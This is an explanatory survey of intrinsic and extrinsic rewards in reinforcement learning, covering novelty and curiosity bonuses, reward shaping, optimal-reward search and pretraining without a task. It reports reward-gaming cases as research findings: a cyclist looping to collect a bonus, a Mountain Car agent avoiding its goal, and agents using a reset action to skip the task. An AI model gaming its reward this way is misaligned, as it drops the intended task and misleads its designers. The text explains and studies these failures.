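# Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in training general-purpose agents: what reward design without a task has and has not shown

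## What separates an intrinsic reward from an extrinsic one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical signal, the reward. Usually the reward is extrinsic, which means it tracks a task set for the agent, such as scoring points in a game or walking a simulated robot across a room. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have also trained agents on intrinsic rewards, which are computed from the agent's own predictions, memory or behaviour, without reference to any task. An agent may earn an intrinsic reward for entering a place it has seldom visited, or for meeting an event it failed to predict.

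Intrinsic rewards appeal to people who want general-purpose agents because someone has to write a new extrinsic reward for every task, and what an agent learns from one often transfers poorly to the next. An agent that first trains on intrinsic rewards for a long time might learn a later task faster, or do it without further training. To judge whether this works, we need a definition of "intrinsic" that applies even in difficult cases. The obvious definition, that the reward comes from inside the agent, fails in some of them.

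### A grid with a key, a door and a goal

In one example, an agent moves through two side-by-side rooms, each a three-by-three grid of cells, with a locked door in the middle of the wall between them. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of the left room. A key is in the top-left corner of the same room, and the goal is the bottom-right corner of the right room. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up the key by entering its cell, and it can pass through the door only with the key. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, or episode.

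The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's cell and whether the agent holds the key. There are 27 reachable states, because the agent can be in eight cells of the left room without the key and in all nineteen cells, counting the doorway, with it. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The states and actions, together with the rules of movement, a starting state and a reward function, make up a Markov decision process.

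An agent does not simply maximise its next reward. It maximises the expected return, a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, and that γ is 0.99. The shortest route (up to the key, across to the door, down to the goal) takes ten steps and has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. A policy that takes forty steps to reach the goal has a return of about 0.68.

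One more quantity will matter later. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is the sum over all states of d(s) times the reward there, divided by 1 − γ. So the occupancy measure holds everything about a policy that such a reward can score. A policy that shuffles about near the start has nearly all its occupancy on a few cells of the left room and none beyond the door.

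### Two rewards for the same walk

The reward of 1 at the goal is extrinsic. The agent could also count its visits to each cell and receive an intrinsic reward of 1/√N on entering a cell for the Nth time. This reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) list a reward of this form in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* among those researchers use to train agents before any task exists.

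The two rewards are identical when the agent first reaches the goal cell, but by the hundredth visit the intrinsic reward is a tenth of the extrinsic one. They diverge because the extrinsic reward depends on where the goal is, while the intrinsic reward depends on the agent's tally of its visits. Moving the goal to another corner therefore removes the extrinsic reward for visiting the old cell without changing the intrinsic reward. If the tally is erased instead, the intrinsic reward returns to 1 in every cell and the extrinsic reward stays the same.

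As a working definition, an extrinsic reward, or task reward, depends on whether the agent is doing a task that someone outside it has specified. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own predictions, memory, skills or confidence, and its formula does not refer to a task. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) make a similar distinction in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, where an extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function that the agent's earlier experience does not affect. Lintunen (2025) points out in *VendiRL* that intrinsic rewards are awkward to learn from because they typically change as the agent learns. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards at different times, for reasons that the state does not record.

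### Why "inside the agent" is a poor test

The two terms come from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward, and he explained this by an intrinsic drive to manipulate things. The finding conflicted with the drive theory of the time, which traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) revisits the definitions of both terms. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation means doing it for some separate outcome. Barto and Singh (2004) brought the distinction into machine learning in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, hoping to build agents that collect reusable skills.

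An animal's reward signals all come from its nervous system, whether the trigger is a pat on the head, a drink of water or a stray memory. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards therefore can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the animal. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning can obscure this because it shows rewards arriving from a box marked "environment", which makes every reward look extrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that the agent in the diagram is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot, and that the "environment" includes the rest of the body and brain.

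The source of the information behind a reward doesn't separate the two kinds either. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, observe that both kinds depend on information from inside and outside the animal. Food, the standard extrinsic reward, is more rewarding when the animal is hungry, and the monkeys' interest in the puzzles, the standard intrinsic case, depended a good deal on the puzzles themselves. The same holds in software, where the line of code that checks for the goal cell and the line that looks up the visit count may be next to each other in one file.

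Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use homework to show that an internal motive can still be extrinsic. A child who works to avoid a parent's punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. A robot's reward for keeping its battery charged is also internal but extrinsic. The battery is inside the robot, but somebody had to know what the battery sensor measures and decide that a high reading is good.

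The difference lies in what the reward signal depends on. Oudeyer and Kaplan draw on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who noticed that novelty, surprise and complexity all arise from comparing one piece of information with another. On their account, a motivation is intrinsic if it rests on such comparisons regardless of what the information means, so searching for surprising situations of any kind is intrinsically motivated, but searching for water is not. Singh and colleagues give an example of a reward that depends on the agent's past in this way, and so cannot be predicted from the outside world alone. The reward for an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state.

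Barto doubts that a clean line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards, though he still thinks the distinction is useful. He and Singh's group place rewards on a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves reproductive success, with eating near one end and childhood play nearer the other. His doubt seems right for animals, because nobody has assigned them a task and reproduction is the only standard available. When an engineer has written down an agent's task, anyone can check whether a reward's formula refers to it. But the distinction becomes a matter of degree again when a designer picks one intrinsic reward over another because it tends to help with the sort of task they have in mind, since those tasks influence the choice of formula even though the formula doesn't mention them.

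### Measuring information without meaning

If an intrinsic reward compares information without regard to its meaning, information theory is the natural way to describe it, and many intrinsic reward formulas use an information-theoretic quantity.

- Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity X is, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so an agent equally likely to be in any of eight cells has an entropy of 3 bits and an agent that never leaves one cell has an entropy of 0.
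- Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), so if a coin toss decides which of the two rooms the agent ends in, the toss and the room share 1 bit.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q, by D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), which is 0 only when the two agree everywhere and generally changes if p and q swap places.

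### Cases that strain the definition

A designer worried that an agent will never stumble on the goal might add a hand-written reward for getting closer to it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) compares such a reward with another of the same form, γφ(after) − φ(before), where φ scores how desirable a situation is. In the first, φ is minus the distance to the goal; in the second, φ is the number of different cells visited so far. The paper treats both as "pseudo-rewards" that steer learning, and separates them formally by what each may depend on. Reward shaping may use only the current state, the action and the next state, while intrinsic motivation may use the agent's entire history.

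By the working definition, the distance hint is extrinsic because it contains the goal's position. The grid also shows that a useful hint needs more task knowledge than that. At the start, the goal is six cells away, counting along rows and columns. A step to the right gives a reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05. A step up, towards the key, gives 0.99 × (−7) + 6 = −0.93. The hint therefore draws the agent towards the wall and penalizes the first move of the only route that works. The count of visited cells does not depend on the goal's position, so it cannot mislead the agent in this way.

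Dependence on history does not by itself make a reward intrinsic. A reward for picking up the key for the first time depends on memory, but also on a designer who knew that the key matters, so it is extrinsic, or at best in between. Even with the visit tally, the designer's choice of what to count can tell the agent something about what is worth noticing. If the tally counts cells, picking up the key doesn't change the reward until the door opens. If it counts full states, every cell of the left room becomes new again once the agent has the key, which gives the agent a reason to fetch it.

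The same formula can define either an extrinsic or an intrinsic reward, depending on where the goal came from. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching a target cell. It is extrinsic if a person chose the cell, but intrinsic if the agent drew the cell from its own memory as something to practise, because the goal then does not come from an outside task.

In language model training, a reward model is a neural network that learns from people's ratings to predict how highly they would rate a new answer. The reward it produces is extrinsic because it estimates a standard that people set. This is true even though the reward model runs within the training software and may share most of its weights with the language model. It is also true if developers keep updating the reward model as the language model changes, which makes the reward shift over time much as a visit count does.

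A reward for a language model's confidence in its own answer is intrinsic, because a program can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, with no answer key or human grader. A reward for matching a known answer is extrinsic, even if the two rewards agree on nearly every question. "Intrinsic" describes only how a program computes the reward, and a model trained this way still depends on human help. People chose the questions, and the model's confidence is informative only because it was trained earlier on a great deal of human writing.

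### A bonus during the task, or the only reward before it

Researchers use intrinsic rewards in two ways, and evidence about one tells less about the other than the shared name suggests. The first way is to add the intrinsic reward to the task reward:

r = r_task + β × r_intrinsic

Aubret and colleagues give the general form as a weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, in which either weight may be zero. When added to a task reward, an intrinsic reward acts as an exploration bonus, and β sets its strength. With β at 0.1, entering a new cell of the grid gives a reward of 0.1, entering it for the hundredth time gives 0.01, and reaching the goal still gives 1. The bonus encourages the agent to explore at first, then fades. With β at 1, a tour of unvisited cells early in training yields far more reward than the goal. Lidayan and colleagues note that, more generally, the policy that maximises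 the sum often does not maximise the task reward.

The second way is reward-free pretraining, in which the task reward has no weight because there is no task yet. In the usual sequence, as Xie and colleagues describe it, the agent interacts with its surroundings for a long period on intrinsic reward alone, then receives a downstream task and adapts to it. It may carry over a policy that explores well, a set of skills, a way of encoding what it sees, or simply the recorded experience. In the grid, an agent rewarded for reaching rarely visited cells has reason to learn to fetch the key and open the door, since nine unvisited cells lie behind it. The agent has then already learned much of what it needs if the task turns out to be "go to the top-right corner", but its trips through the door were mostly wasted if the task is "stay next to the key".

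Using a bonus to help an agent find a single existing reward is much less demanding than pretraining it for a reward that nobody has specified yet.

### How to tell whether anything carried over

Two measurements are common. Zero-shot performance is how well the agent does on a downstream task before practising that task. The agent still has to be given the task in some form, such as a target cell or a batch of stored states labelled with their rewards under the new task. The batch gives the agent reward labels, so a zero-shot score means little unless readers know which labels the agent saw and how many. Few-shot adaptation is how well the agent does after a small, stated amount of practice on the task.

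Neither number means much without a comparison. Suppose the agent pretrained on rare cells gets fifty practice episodes with the new goal and then reaches it in 60 attempts out of 100. It can be compared with an agent that learns from scratch, using the same algorithm and the same fifty episodes but starting from random settings. If that agent succeeds 5 times in 100, pretraining looks like a twelvefold gain. The pretrained agent can also be compared with a task-supervised reference, an agent trained on the task reward until it stops improving. If the reference succeeds 95 times in 100, the pretrained agent has reached 63 per cent of what is attainable. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can make the result look much better or worse than it is.

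The comparison with training from scratch also leaves out the practice used in pretraining. If pretraining took ten thousand episodes, an agent that spent all of them on the task might have matched the reference long before they ran out. Pretraining is worthwhile only when the designer can reuse it across many tasks, or when practice on the real task is scarce or dangerous. For this reason, Barto holds that tests of intrinsically motivated agents should cover collections of tasks. Studies differ in which tasks they include, how much practice they allow on each, and whether they count the pretraining steps towards the total. Xie and colleagues remark that much of the research on pretraining uses different experimental settings, so two reported gains of the same size may not be equivalent.

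## Why train an agent on anything other than its task?

Some agents do a task better when they train on a reward other than the task reward. Training this way risks teaching the agent something its designer doesn't want, whereas an agent that trains on the task reward is at least pursuing what the designer wants. To study this, we have to distinguish the reward that the agent learns from and the score that the designer uses to judge it.

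### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to do so. Take a particular agent A, including its learning algorithm and all its limitations, and a set of reward functions that it could learn from. Draw an environment at random from those it may face, let the agent spend a lifetime there learning from reward r, and record the history h of everything that happens. A fitness function F then gives the history a score. The optimal reward r* is the one with the highest expected score:

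r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The term "fitness" comes from biology, but F can be any measure, such as the total task reward. If the candidates include a reward equal to each change in fitness, the optimal reward by definition can't do worse than that one. Experiments are needed to show whether another reward does better.

In their hungry-thirsty example, the agent lives in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary between lifetimes but not within one. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After it drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

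Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agent learned from each reward for 75,000 steps. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. It contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst had such a penalty, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive kept the agent hydrated but left it too little time to eat.

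In every environment, water leads to food many steps later. With the penalty, the agent doesn't have to discover this, but it still has to learn where the water is, because that changes from one lifetime to the next.

In another experiment, the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched penalised a half-open box slightly less than a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05 for a hungry agent). The agent therefore practised opening boxes before food appeared, and ate at a nearly constant rate afterwards. This resembles reward-free pretraining, but the search selected the reward for its effect on eating, which requires knowing the later task.

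### What a different reward can make up for

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a reward other than the task's helps because the agent is bounded. It may be unable to plan far ahead, remember much or represent its surroundings accurately. When such an agent pursues the task reward, it falls short of the best possible behaviour, and another reward may bring it closer.

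Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm but plans only d steps ahead. If the worm is more than d steps away, every action looks equally good and the bird moves at random. They added the reward of 1 − 1/c for actions the agent has not taken recently, and tuned its weight for each planning depth.

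At a planning depth of 0, the bird acts randomly under any reward, so the addition made no difference. At intermediate depths, the addition helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At a depth of 8, which is enough to find the worm from anywhere, the addition gave no benefit because the task reward alone already produced the best behaviour.

The paper conjectures that the same holds in general. An unbounded agent, which can follow the best possible rule for choosing actions from its history, gets as much task reward as possible, so no other reward can improve it. It would still explore, but only when it expected to gain more task reward than it gave up by exploring. If the conjecture is right, designers will gain less from a separate reward as agents improve, and a reward that helps a weak agent may do nothing for a stronger one.

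Limits on perception and memory matter too, not just planning depth. In another version, the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only from the worm's own cell, and it did not remember which corridors it had just checked. With the task reward alone, it ate about 0.009 worms per thousand steps, compared with 6 for a bird moving at random. Singh and colleagues explain that the bird's model of the world wrongly predicts food where it has eaten before, so the bird gets stuck. With the best mix of task and recency rewards, it ate 75 worms per thousand steps, compared with 115 for an agent that kept track of where the worm could be.

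Sorg and colleagues also studied birds whose models of the world were wrong in one place. In one grid, the bird could not tell apart two positions inside a dark room. In another, a fan blew it backwards. The best rewards penalized going where the bird's predictions were poor, whereas many curiosity rewards encourage it. In the windy grid, the bird got 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.081 with the reward tuned for the windy grid, and 0.034 with the task reward alone. This is modest evidence that a reward can carry over between environments, at least when the same agent faces a similar difficulty in both.

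### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward that changes behaviour for the better can also change it for the worse. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a task reward can never change the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

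F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. This is potential-based shaping, the form of the distance hint in the grid with the key and door. To see why it is safe, add up the bonuses along any path, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is bounded, and is 0 once an episode has ended, the remaining term depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, and the ranking of policies does not change.

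In the grid, the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the agent starts six cells away, so the hint adds exactly 6 to every return. The return for the ten-step route rises from 0.91 to 6.91, and for a forty-step route from 0.68 to 6.68. An agent that never reaches the goal gets 6. The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it, and the hint still steers an untrained agent towards the wrong wall.

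By the theorem's converse, any addition without this form changes the optimal policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to designers with certain kinds of partial knowledge of how the environment behaves. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to additions without the required form. In one, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap. With a potential-based bonus, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding back, apart from discounting.

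Most novelty bonuses fail the condition for a similar reason. The visit bonus 1/√N is always positive, so an agent that walks in a loop gains reward at every step and never loses any. The bonus also depends on the visit count N, which is not part of the state in the original problem, so no function Φ(s) can reproduce it.

For a bounded agent, however, leaving the optimal policy unchanged can be a drawback. Singh and colleagues (2010) note that shaping is equivalent to giving a learner different initial estimates of how good each action is, which the learner eventually overwrites. The bird that hallucinates worms needs to keep exploring for its whole life, but its best policy according to its faulty model is to stay put, and shaping by definition leaves that policy in place. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler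 bonuses, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to bring novelty bonuses within the theory. They define the state to include everything the agent has experienced, and assume a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Learning then becomes part of the problem, and an action can be valuable because of what it reveals. This is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

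The current value of an agent's situation combines how good its position looked before it had learned anything with how much its experience since then raises the return it can expect. The second part is the value of information. Searching an empty part of a maze has this kind of value because it narrows down where the goal can be, while watching random images on a television does not. A novelty bonus is a rough guide to the value of information, and it misleads the agent when an experience's novelty doesn't match how useful its information is.

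The potential can now be a function φ(h) of the whole history. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of the form γφ(after) − φ(before), and only those, are guaranteed to leave the optimal learning algorithm unchanged. This is useful to someone searching for a learning algorithm, but most designers run one algorithm and care about the final policy. For them, the paper proves that the bonus eventually becomes harmless if φ has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a φ must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the bonus can give no policy a noticeable advantage.

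The number of different cells visited is such a potential. Once the agent has entered all nineteen cells of the grid, every further move earns the same reward, 0.99 × 19 − 19 = −0.19. The agent's latest prediction error does not qualify because it can fall as well as rise. The paper suggests replacing part of it with the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples.

One test of the idea used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to reach a flag. A bonus for distance from the valley floor led the agent to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the bonus each time it rolled back. When the potential was instead a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the agent learned to reach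 the flag sooner and continued to reach it.

This is a good reason to rewrite exploration bonuses, but it does not apply to pretraining without a task. If the task reward is 0 everywhere, a potential-based bonus gives every policy the same total reward, so no behaviour is better to learn than any other. Intrinsic rewards for pretraining have to favour some policies over others, so they will conflict with some later tasks.

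### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Trying every candidate reward works only when the reward has a few adjustable numbers. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the reward in small steps while the agent was running. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to a reward that a neural network computes from the agent's entire history.

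Each lifetime in the experiments consists of many episodes and begins with a randomly initialised policy. The agent updates its policy using only the network's reward. An outer loop calculates how a small change to the network would have altered those updates, then adjusts the network to increase the task reward over the whole lifetime. Only the network carries over to the next lifetime. The task still has a large influence, because the outer loop maximises task reward and the network receives past task rewards as input.

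The rewards came to encode several kinds of knowledge about small grid worlds:

- When an invisible goal stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes, the network rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then rewarded going back to it. Two standard novelty bonuses went on encouraging exploration after that point.
- When object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5, the network encouraged the agent to try A and C, penalized B, and then favoured whichever of A and C had turned out better.
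- When the agent needed a key to open any of the boxes, the network led it to fetch the key first. Agents that learned from the task reward alone never opened a box.
- When the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes, the network began to penalize the current best choice a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's behaviour more varied and helped it adapt.

Much of the speed of learning in these tests comes from earlier lifetimes on similar tasks, which the novelty bonuses did not have, so methods that carry over a policy are a fairer comparison. One of these, RL², trains a policy with memory across many lifetimes, and it outperformed the learned reward when the agent and its controls stayed the same. But when Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down, the learned reward could still train a new agent, while RL² and another policy-transfer method, MAML,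 did poorly. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for agents that used a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward capturing what to achieve, whereas a policy captures how to achieve it with one particular set of controls. These tests changed the learner and the effects of its actions, but not the family of tasks.

### A searched reward on a new task

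Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a reward found by search would help on a task the search had not included, and whether it would withstand a new loophole. Metoyer publicly committed to the main tests before the search began and published the study in November.

The agent plays puzzles in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Its bonus depends on four generic events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event relieves a "need" h, which starts every episode at 0.5. The bonus at each step is the fall in

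V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The search set twelve numbers: the weight w of each need, how much its event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. In the reward that Metoyer eventually selected, the need for doors and boxes has a weight of 0.406. The first door or box event in an episode reduces that need to zero and gives a reward of 0.406 × 0.5², or about 0.10. Later events give no reward because the need never grows back.

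Metoyer used two search methods to generate 120 candidate rewards each. CMA-ES samples mostly near earlier successes, while random search does not use earlier results. Metoyer added each candidate to the task reward and trained three agents on each of two puzzles, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. Together with repeat tests of the finalists, this took 1,560 training runs. Metoyer then compared the best reward from each method with three alternatives, using 20 new runs per puzzle. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, with the number of runs that solved the puzzle in brackets.

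| Added reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (not in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Found by random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The pre-registered tests compared the CMA-ES reward with the task reward alone, the novelty bonus, and the random-search reward on average success. The CMA-ES reward beat all three on KeyCorridor, the new puzzle, and all but the random-search reward on the two search puzzles. Metoyer also planned to report the counts of solved runs and every comparison with the hand-designed reward, but registered no tests for them, so those results are descriptive.

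The searched reward transferred weakly to KeyCorridor, where 4 of 20 runs solved the puzzle, compared with all 20 under the hand-designed reward. Apart from rewarding exploration, the hand-designed reward responded to only two events there: picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. Without that help on UnlockPickup, it used generic events and did much worse than the searched reward. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward rewards only the first door the agent opens, leaving nothing for the locked one. The hand-designed reward also differed in having a door need that grew back, and the study did not test the two differences separately.

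### A free reset action

In an earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Metoyer gave agents a hand-designed reward for satisfying needs and an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was still optimal under their reward. A guarantee about optimal policies therefore offers little protection when an agent doesn't learn one.

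The new study repeated the test with the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer trained new agents on DoorKey, with and without a free action that set every need to zero. The search had not included this action. With the action, average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Metoyer had registered a prediction that success would collapse before collecting the data. The number of runs that solved the puzzle fell from 20 to 4, and agents with the action did worse than agents with no added reward (0.286). The last two comparisons are descriptive, and the second used a different set of runs.

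The cap on the bonus did not prevent the collapse. An agent can collect at most 0.64 in an episode, and a reset on the first step gives the agent all of it. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening things then stay at zero, so fetching the key and opening the door add no bonus for the rest of the episode. Late in training, the agents pressed the reset button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from random choice among seven actions. Their behaviour also stayed far more random than that of agents without the reset. This looks more like a loss of guidance than a fixation on the button, though it doesn't explain why they did worse than agents with no bonus.

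In the optimal reward problem, a reward's score depends only on the environments in the search, so the search did not select against a reward with this weakness. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search and choosing tasks that differ more in structure than two key-and-door puzzles.

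## How do rewards for surprise and novelty work?

Most researchers write an intrinsic reward formula by hand instead of searching for one as Metoyer did. They base it on a general idea of what an agent should seek out and hope that it suits many environments. Aubret and colleagues sort these formulas into surprise, novelty and skill learning. A surprise reward is higher when the agent fails to predict what happens, and a novelty reward is higher in situations the agent has seldom met. Both are often high in the same situations, because agents tend to predict badly where they have little experience. But a new corridor that looks like all the others is novel without being surprising, and a coin toss is still surprising after ten thousand tosses, even though neither result is new.

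### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the visit bonus from the grid with the key and door, 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state:

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Because the reward shrinks with each visit, an agent earns more by spreading its visits out. A hundred visits to one cell earn about 18.6 in total, while ten visits to each of ten cells earn about 50.2.

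Counting breaks down when the agent sees through a camera. Hardly any two images match pixel for pixel, so nearly every state has a count of 1 and earns the full reward. One remedy is to group similar images and count the groups. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with SimHash, which turns an image's features φ(s) into a short code:

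h(s) = sign(A φ(s))

Here A is a fixed matrix of random numbers, and the code keeps only the sign of each result. A code of 16 signs has 65,536 possible values, and similar images tend to share one. In MiniGrid, Kayal and colleagues found that visit counts gave the best exploration of the four intrinsic rewards they tested when the agent received a compact description of the grid. Visit counts did much worse with colour images, which they attribute mostly to the difficulty of learning good features.

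Another substitute for counting, the elliptical bonus, works on the features directly:

r = √(φᵀC⁻¹φ), where C = I + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

The sum runs over past situations, and I is the identity matrix. If the features are a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell, C holds each cell's past visits plus one, and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of past visits to the current cell. With richer features, a situation that resembles a mixture of earlier ones earns a small bonus, even if the agent has never been in that exact situation.

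### Measuring distances to neighbours

Visit counts encourage an agent to spread its time over many states, and entropy measures how evenly it does so. To reward entropy directly, the agent needs to know how densely its past experience covers the area around each state. *Active pre-training* (APT), which *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduced, estimates this from distances. Where experience is dense, a state's nearest neighbours are close, and where it is sparse, they are far away. The reward for a state with features z is

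r(z) = log(c + (1/k) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖ⁿ)

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours among stored states, n is the number of features and c is a constant.

The distance is raised to the power n because the volume that contains the k nearest neighbours of z grows as the distance to that power. The density around z is roughly k divided by this volume, so the logarithm of distanceⁿ is minus the logarithm of the density, up to a constant. The average of minus the logarithm of the density is the entropy. The standard estimate uses only the kth neighbour, but averaging over all k makes training more stable, according to *APS* (2021), a later method that builds on APT. With one feature, c = 1 and neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the reward is log 1.2, or 0.18. With neighbours at 2, 3 and 4, it is log 4, or 1.39.

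These distances are meaningful only if the features capture meaningful differences. APT learns its features by contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* that Proto-RL, another pretraining method, also rewards distance to nearest neighbours, and that such rewards encourage an agent to cover many states even when it can already predict what happens there.

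### Predicting what happens next

A reward for surprise needs a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The simplest reward is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Suppose the agent's state in the grid is its row, its column, and a 1 or 0 for whether it has the key. When it first enters the key's cell, the model predicts (3, 1, 0) and the outcome is (3, 1, 1), so the reward is 1. Some visits later, the model predicts 0.9 for the last number, and the reward falls to 0.01.

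With camera images, many prediction errors have nothing to do with anything useful. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so its reward stays high although the leaves don't affect it. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) predicts learned features instead of pixels:

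1. An encoder turns the images before and after an action into features, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model guesses from both sets of features which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder as well as the inverse model to improve this guess.
3. A forward model uses φ(sₜ) and the action to make a prediction, φ̂(sₜ₊₁), of the next features.
4. The agent receives the forward model's error as its reward, r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η sets the scale.

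The second step filters out the leaves. Their movement does not help predict the agent's action, so training does not lead the encoder to represent them. Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze by replacing 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. An agent that received both the ICM reward and a task reward for reaching the goal still achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

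The filter may remove too much, because good features should also cover things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as another vehicle, and guessing the agent's own action may not require these. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) raises this problem and compares several kinds of features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well, and ICM features beat them in only 55 per cent of the Atari video games tested. Random features have the advantage of giving the forward model a fixed target. However, in two tests on new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, what agents had learned with ICM features carried over both times, while what they had learned with random features carried over only once.

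### Predicting a random network

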